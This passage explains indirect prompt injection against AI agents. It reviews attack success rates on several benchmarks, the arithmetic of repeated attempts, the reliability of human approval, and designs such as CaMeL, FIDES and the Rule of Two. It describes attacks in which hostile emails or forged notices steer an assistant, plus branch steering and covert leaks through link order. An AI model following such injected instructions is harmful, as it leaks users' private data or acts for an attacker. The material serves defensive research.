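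The safeguards may also differ between companies. Gray Swan tested Claude models without their injection safeguards, but tested other companies' models as offered to the public, with whatever protection those included. The best of the other models in the September test was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models have a large lead, but the figures come from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic helped create the benchmark.

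The choice of attacker can favour some models. Gray Swan also ran Shade on 85 recorded agent tasks for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report urges caution in comparing models because the attacker had trained against Claude. Attacks developed on one company's models may work less well on another's, which would make the other company's models look safer than they are. Replaying a recorded task on a different model can also cause unexpected behaviour.

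Newer models have improved on some of these measures. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks and 99.99% of direct ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Indirect attacks therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, nearly 300 times as often as direct ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, though the model was more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

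PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only benchmark known to have produced successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. One confirmed success shows that a model is not immune, whatever its average score.

Independent testing is less reassuring than the lowest rates above. A substantial share of the attacks in *INFUSE* affected the agents' behaviour, and more capable models were not reliably safer. Explicit refusals were rare, so users may seldom learn that a document contained an attack, even when the attack fails.

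### Repeated attempts

A small success rate matters more when an attacker can try many times. The table uses the earlier formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, with a range of success rates.

| Success per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 14.0% | 63.4% | 86.6% |
| 10% | 79.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula fails when some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In July's screen-control test, 0.54% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded. All the successes came in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts at each should have broken about 66% of them, or nine. The average therefore overstated the risk in 13 scenarios and greatly understated it in the other one.

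For tasks with different success rates s₁ to s_m, the expected share broken after n independent attempts on each is

(1/m) × Σ [ 1 − (1 − sᵢ)ⁿ ]

If every injection attempt has the same independent probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p varies between scenarios, the average chance of at least one success is never higher than the result of putting the average p into this formula. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. At that rate, the formula would give about a 95% chance of success within 15 attempts, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

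Attempts can also succeed or fail together. In the earlier example of one email to each of 100 employees, suppose the wording works either on everyone or on no one. The chance that at least one email succeeds is then 1% instead of 63%, but a success affects all 100 employees. The expected number of victims is one in both cases.

### The developers' reply

Anthropic cites *The attacker moves second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which found that defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt to them. The jump from 2.68% to 90.93% for Opus 5 fits that finding. Anthropic considers the stronger Shade test a stress test rather than an estimate of real risk, because the attacker trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the exact setup, and repeated failures may expose them. But the setup is easier to guess when a company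 gives all its employees the same widely sold assistant.

Developers answer that an imperfect defence can still be useful. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes using models trained to resist injected instructions alongside injection detectors and safeguards in the surrounding software. Google argues that these layers make attacks more difficult and expensive, and push attackers towards methods that need more resources or are easier to detect. If attempts are independent, lowering the success rate from 10% to 0.1% raises the average number of attempts needed for one success from 10 to 1,000.

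How much that increase helps depends on how expensive or risky each attempt is. Sending another thousand emails costs a criminal almost nothing, unless the emails lead to detection. A targeted attack on a finance director becomes much harder, because one suspicious message could alert the company. Fast retraining also makes old attacks stop working, so attackers have to find new ones. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to try to find weaknesses before criminals do, but this works only to the extent that GPT-Red finds the weaknesses criminals would find.

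The developers do not promise a complete solution. Google writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Google DeepMind, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), expects robustness to require defences at every level, from the model's understanding of an attack down to the hardware. Anthropic calls prevention one of its highest priorities for agents and continues to add safeguards. David C similarly advises planning for some injections to succeed, which means also limiting what an assistant has permission to do when it obeys one.

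## Limiting what an assistant can do after reading untrusted content

Training and filters lower the chance that a model follows the hostile email. Other defences are designed for the times when it sometimes still does, and restrict what can happen next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Ordinary software enforces this, so the protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

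### Simple limits

The simplest limit is to remove tools the assistant does not need, such as email for an assistant that only answers questions about company rules. For more varied work, the model can choose the tools it needs before it reads any documents, and the software then switches off the rest. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested this method on GPT-4o in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, and successful injections fell from 152 to 20. This method cannot help when the attacker's aim requires the same tool as the user's task.

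A list of permitted destinations can block a leak, but attackers can misuse the sites on it, as happened with a Microsoft service in the EchoLeak attack. A stricter list names individual recipients and accounts as well as sites. Software can also refuse to load outside images, but data can still leak through links and the assistant's own tools.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the three conditions for data theft into a design rule. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these properties:

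- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

The last property covers more than theft, since deleting a file or making a payment also changes something. The employee's assistant has all three properties. The company could let it read only mail from trusted senders, keep it out of her private files and mailbox, or require her approval before it sends an email.

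The assistant could also follow the rule by using separate sessions, looking up hotels on the web in one, without access to her mailbox, and preparing her expense claim in another. Greshake and colleagues showed that an injection saved in one session can take effect in the next, so a shared memory would weaken the separation.

Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent misinformation in the agent's answers and that some useful tasks need all three properties. It requires supervision, such as human approval, for those tasks.

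### How well people supervise

GitHub Copilot Chat can read files on its own but asks the user to approve other tool calls. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of such requests. Most of these requests are presumably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes better evidence, from a controlled study that Anthropic published in August. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command during a session with the agent, and only 13.6% refused. Anthropic's auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands. According to Respira (2026), the refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after about fifty requests.

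Paid testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files, and Anthropic was making a case for its own product. Still, the result suggests that routine human approval adds little to an automatic check. If people's errors were independent of the check's, 11% of dangerous commands would get past the check and people would approve 86.4% of those, so 9.5% would still go through.

### How CaMeL works

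CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, uses fixed rules to settle many cases without asking the user. It builds on Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which proposed dividing the work between two models. A planner receives the user's request and can use tools, while a reader without tools processes the untrusted text. The planner never sees that text, and it refers to the reader's results by name without seeing what they contain.

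This division left a gap. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using the DeepMind team's example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes could make the reader return the attacker's address instead. The planner cannot see the address, so it would send the document to the attacker.

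CaMeL adds an interpreter, a conventional program that runs the plan and tracks the data:

1. The planner turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of the Python language, before either model reads any documents.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, it calls the reader and can require an answer in a fixed format, such as a number or an email address.
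3. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. A value derived from untrusted text is also untrusted.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against that tool's policy. It then runs the call, blocks it or asks the user.

The reader's job is easier than the planner's, so a small model on the user's own computer might do it. The company providing the planner would then never receive the user's documents.

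### The meal allowance in CaMeL

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to find her daily meal allowance and email it to her manager. In simplified form, the planner might write:

```
manager   = look_up_manager()
documents = search("daily meal allowance")
amount    = ask_reader("What is the daily allowance?", documents, format=number)
send_email(to=manager, body=amount)
```

The search returns the two policies, the forged notice and the hostile email. The email's instruction to forward her messages may fool the reader, but the reader has no email tool and can return only a number. The program has no step that forwards messages, and the documents cannot add one.

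The interpreter tags `amount` as untrusted because it came from the documents, and `manager` as trusted because it came from the staff directory. If the policy for sending email requires only a trusted recipient, the message goes out.

Suppose she asks the assistant to send her receipts to the address given in the travel policy. The assistant has to get the address from the documents, and the hostile email could supply a different one. The interpreter tags any address the reader returns as untrusted, so it stops for her approval before sending. She still has to notice if the address is wrong, but she has only one address to check rather than a stream of routine requests.

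The forged notice can still succeed in the first task. Its $110 is a valid number, and the policy checks who receives the email, not whether the amount is correct, so the manager could receive the wrong allowance even if the system works as designed.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Researchers usually test these designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated environment with 70 tools and 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking. It plants injections in the data that the tools return, then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

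*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all of the benchmark's attacks while keeping comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give its task completion rate as 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a rerun of CaMeL in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

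The rerun used an adapted version of CaMeL's published code, which may explain part of the difference. CaMeL's performance also depends on how well developers document their tools, because its planner has to write code for a tool's output without seeing it. An ordinary agent can look at the output and work out its structure. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add full descriptions of every tool's output to get reasonable results.

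Even then, CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models on a set of industrial maintenance tasks. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planner had committed to a program before seeing the data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected result can add a step, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program.

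### Labels that follow the data

Costa's team at Microsoft built FIDES, which uses *information-flow labels*. One label records whether data is trusted, and another records who may read it. Anything derived from trusted and untrusted data together is untrusted. Anything derived from two documents has only the readers that both documents allow:

readers(answer) = readers(document 1) ∩ readers(document 2)

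All staff may read the travel policy, but only the employee and the outside sender may read the hostile email. An answer based on both can therefore go only to the employee.

FIDES checks two kinds of policy before a tool call. One permits a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the choice to take it. The other permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read all the data in it. Developers can require either or both for a given tool.

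Unlike CaMeL, FIDES plans one step at a time, and its planner can open a hidden value when the task requires it. Opening an untrusted value makes the whole context untrusted, which blocks many later actions. To avoid this, the planner can send the reader a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting. The answer is a single bit, which is too little to contain a command but can still be wrong.

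None of *AgentDojo*'s injections succeeded against FIDES with policy checks, compared with 21 without them. The table shows the percentage of tasks GPT-4o completed without an attack, and how many tasks required the agent to choose its actions based on what it read.

| Area | Tasks that depend on what the agent reads | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
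|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5.0 | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 10.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 43.8 | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 42.9 | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES lost the most in banking and Slack, where the plan most often depends on what the agent reads. Many banking tasks, such as paying a bill, require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids. In travel, GPT-4o often had trouble using the hidden values. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 raised FIDES's score there from 41% to 68%, so better models can recover some of the lost tasks under the same policy.

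The labels in this test were unusually accurate because Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company does not know in advance where an attacker will put hostile text. If it labels as trusted a folder that an attacker can write to, the guarantee fails for everything in that folder.

### Designs for narrower assistants

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to become reliably safe with current models, so developers should build agents that do less. They describe six patterns for building such agents, some of which overlap.

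| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it appears only in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a false answer about its own document |
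| Dual LLM | A planner uses untrusted values by name, without seeing them | Corrupt those values |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence earlier steps, such as a database search |

An action selector might be enough for the meal allowance question. The assistant would recognise the question and return a link to the current travel policy, which finance maintains. It would never state an amount, so neither the forged notice nor the 2023 policy could make it give the wrong one. But somebody would have to set up each action in advance, and the assistant could not check her travel dates or fill in a claim.

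### Successors in 2026

Some newer designs try to reduce how often an agent needs approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, which builds on FIDES. Its planner takes the policies into account and searches for a route that complies with them. With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the *AgentDojo* tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%).

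Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document once, instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This is convenient when the list is genuine, but if the email contains hidden text, the user also endorses instructions she cannot see. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would stop harmful actions and left the design of the approval screen to future work.

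Assistants made up of several agents create another gap. Peters-Gill's team applied CaMeL separately to a coordinating agent and each of its specialist agents. The coordinator kept untrusted database text away from its own planner but included it in a message to an agent that could send email. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planner read the injection and added a step to send private data to the attacker.

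Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the tags attached. It was tested on a version of *AgentDojo* with several agents, using 949 attack cases per model. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate protection and zero with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successful attacks were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark's fixed attacks provide little evidence of how much the design would help a current model against an attacker who adapts.

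The guarantee also depends on the interpreter being correct. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge a known weakness in CaMeL's interpreter, inherited by multi-CaMeL, that can leave a value tagged as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) addresses a related problem by verifying plans before they run, using temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events.

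Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner prepares in advance for many possible screens. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL on *AgentDojo*.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 109 of the test tasks without protection. With the protected design, it solved 57% of those tasks within five attempts, but only 28% on the first. Achieving the higher rate in practice requires somebody who can tell which attempt succeeded.

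### What still gets through

An attacker who cannot add a step to an agent's plan may still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. Foerster's team calls this *branch steering*. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The team tried comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model to check, but attacks got past both defences.

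False information can get past CaMeL and FIDES without any such trick. An injected instruction can make the model that reads a document return an empty summary, and either system will deliver that summary if the recipient is permitted. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL also does not check its final answer to the user. A summary could repeat a document's instruction to forward a file, and the employee might then forward it herself.

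Honest errors also get past these limits. In some of the maintenance tasks, one agent could not find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one. The coordinating agent's program, which was written beforehand, continued as if it had received the requested data. An assistant could similarly use the 2023 allowance for a current trip.

Private data can also leak through the pattern of permitted actions. For example, a website got Claude to spell out the user's name by opening permitted links in order. FIDES does not block such indirect leaks, because Costa's team judged that blocking them would restrict the agent too much.

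### Strict limits or monitored autonomy

The case for strict limits is that attackers look for the cases a defence misses. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that defences inside the model are unlikely to be dependable against powerful adversaries, and that developers should secure the whole system around an unreliable model. Willison calls a 99% detection rate a failing grade in security. Strict limits can also let an agent do more on its own, because actions that comply with a policy need no approval. In Kolluri's tests with o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every action with consequences completed 24.3% of tasks without help, while Prudentia completed 59.1%.

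One objection to strict designs is that they cannot do some tasks. People often want an assistant because they do not know what a document will require. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring. Frustrated users can instead switch off permission requests altogether. Monitoring also covers mistakes that involve no attacker, such as deleting the wrong files, which information-flow labels are not designed to catch.

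Products have moved towards monitoring. Claude Code made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans in August 2026, and Respira reports that OpenAI's Codex added an option to send approvals to an automatic reviewer. Sandboxes are also available, but users may have to turn them on, as with the agent OpenClaw, according to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*. Google has published code for CaMeL and Microsoft has published code for FIDES, so developers can build on those designs.

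Anthropic supports its choice with an evaluation it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so the true success rate could be as high as about 4%. Willison asks for more independent confirmation. He describes a software package whose ordinary-looking setup instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and prefers not to give the agent access to harmful tools and data.

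Tallam and Miller propose three levels of checks, based on how much harm an action could do. Reading public or openly shared company data needs only a basic check of where it came from. Changing the user's own files needs a quick confirmation if untrusted data is involved. Sending email or paying money needs the full policy check and stronger approval. The employee's assistant could then search the policies and fill in her claim with few interruptions. If the hostile email led the assistant to try to send her messages out, that action would face the strictest check. Reading the forged notice would trigger only the basic check, so that check would have to establish whether finance really wrote it.
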